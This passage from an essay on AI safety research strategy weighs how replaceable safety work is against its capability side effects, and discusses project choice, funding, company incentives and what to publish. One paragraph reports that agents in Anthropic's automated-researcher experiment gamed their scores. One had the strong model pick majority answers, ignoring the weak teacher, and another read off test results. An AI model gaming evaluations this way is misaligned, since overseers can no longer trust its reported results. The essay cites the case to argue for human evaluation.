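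With these numbers, the capability side effects are nearly the same, because the work that is harder to replace is also less valuable to companies. The safety gains differ by a factor of four. Knowing how replaceable each project is therefore helps a good deal in judging which is worth a safety researcher's time, but little in judging which does the least harm.

The ranking depends on the last row. If companies cared as much about copied human errors as about loss functions, 80% of that safety gain would also be replaceable, leaving only 2 units, and the test would have no advantage.

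Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers gives some support to the ranking. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective score, and notes that most alignment problems are much messier. It expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. The agents' behaviour showed why evaluation still needs people. On maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the code against tests and read off the result. Both tricks would have raised the score without showing anything about weak supervision.

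### Choosing a project

Safety researchers should prefer questions that companies are unlikely to answer, whether or not they accept the replaceability defence. If they accept it, they have little reason to fear that a new loss function will speed up AI, but also little reason to spend a year on one. If they reject it, they will want to avoid the loss function because it could speed up AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that general capabilities are "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can let others improve them and use the results later.

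Funders can apply the same reasoning. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work matters for both business and safety, and suggests that governments and others acting in the public interest should support specifically the part that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch similarly discusses which alignment problems industry will solve by itself and which it won't.

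The two positions differ on a project with a large safety gain and a capability gain that nobody else would supply. A rule based only on the balance between the two gains allows the project if the safety gain is larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a more cautious rule: avoid general capability gains altogether. One argument for caution is that some safety work has to happen in sequence. If a problem takes four consecutive steps of three years each, adding researchers can't solve it in six years, so a method that shortens the time available may do harm that outweighs its safety benefit.

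*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* goes further and asks for an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. It rejects the excuse that others would soon do the same work, partly because a small early gain can compound into a large one. A commenter objected that if capabilities grow exponentially, an early gain moves the curve forward by a fixed time, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 5% gain is worth about 26 days, whether it comes now or in five years. I think the commenter is right about exponential growth, though faster-than-exponential growth could behave differently.

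Incentives inside companies favour the loss function. *A rocket interpretability analogy* warns that commercial incentives steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that is also useful for capabilities. A team that promises cheaper labels will probably find it easier to get computing power than one that wants to test third-graders. A safety team's name on a paper is weak evidence that the research is relevant to safety, but *Safetywashing* observes that people often treat it as sufficient. *What just happened?* claims that alignment researchers did so much to advance frontier AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

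Safety teams still have reasons to do some work on methods. Nobody can study how a good weak-to-strong method fails until one exists, and a team that builds one learns things it wouldn't learn from reading about it. But if others will publish a suitable method within months, a safety team can usually wait and test that one.

### What to publish

If a method is easy to replace, publishing it does little harm. Keeping it secret would delay others by two months at most, for example, if they would have found it two months later anyway. Secrecy matters more for a method that nobody else would find, but outside safety researchers would also lose the most from not seeing it.

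If a safety team inside an AI company doesn't publish a method, the company's capability teams can still use it, while safety researchers elsewhere can't examine it. Keeping the method from rivals may slow the industry as a whole, but it remains available to one of the companies most able to use it to advance capabilities.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even a vague description of a technique can be enough for others to reproduce it, so leaving out the details may not stop them. For example, if the paper on the 2023 confidence loss had reported the result without the formula, companies would still have learned that a simple change was enough to get it.

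Two papers that assess their own side effects handle capability gains differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which tests models for contradictions where nobody can check the answers, states that it deliberately removed every idea for improving capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which is about learning from specialised feedback, states that it aims to make RLHF more capable and that better reward modelling may hasten the risks from advanced AI. Disclosing the capability gain is the only honest choice for a new weak-to-strong method, because the capability idea and the safety idea are the same, and removing it would leave nothing.

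A study of failures is easier to publish safely, and its value to safety depends on other people reading it. It can still help capabilities somewhat, since a company that knows where a method fails also knows where it can rely on it. Authors can limit this by reporting the failures and the test questions without proposing a fix. They also need to avoid giving false comfort. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* notes that a failed check shows something is wrong, but passing doesn't guarantee safety.
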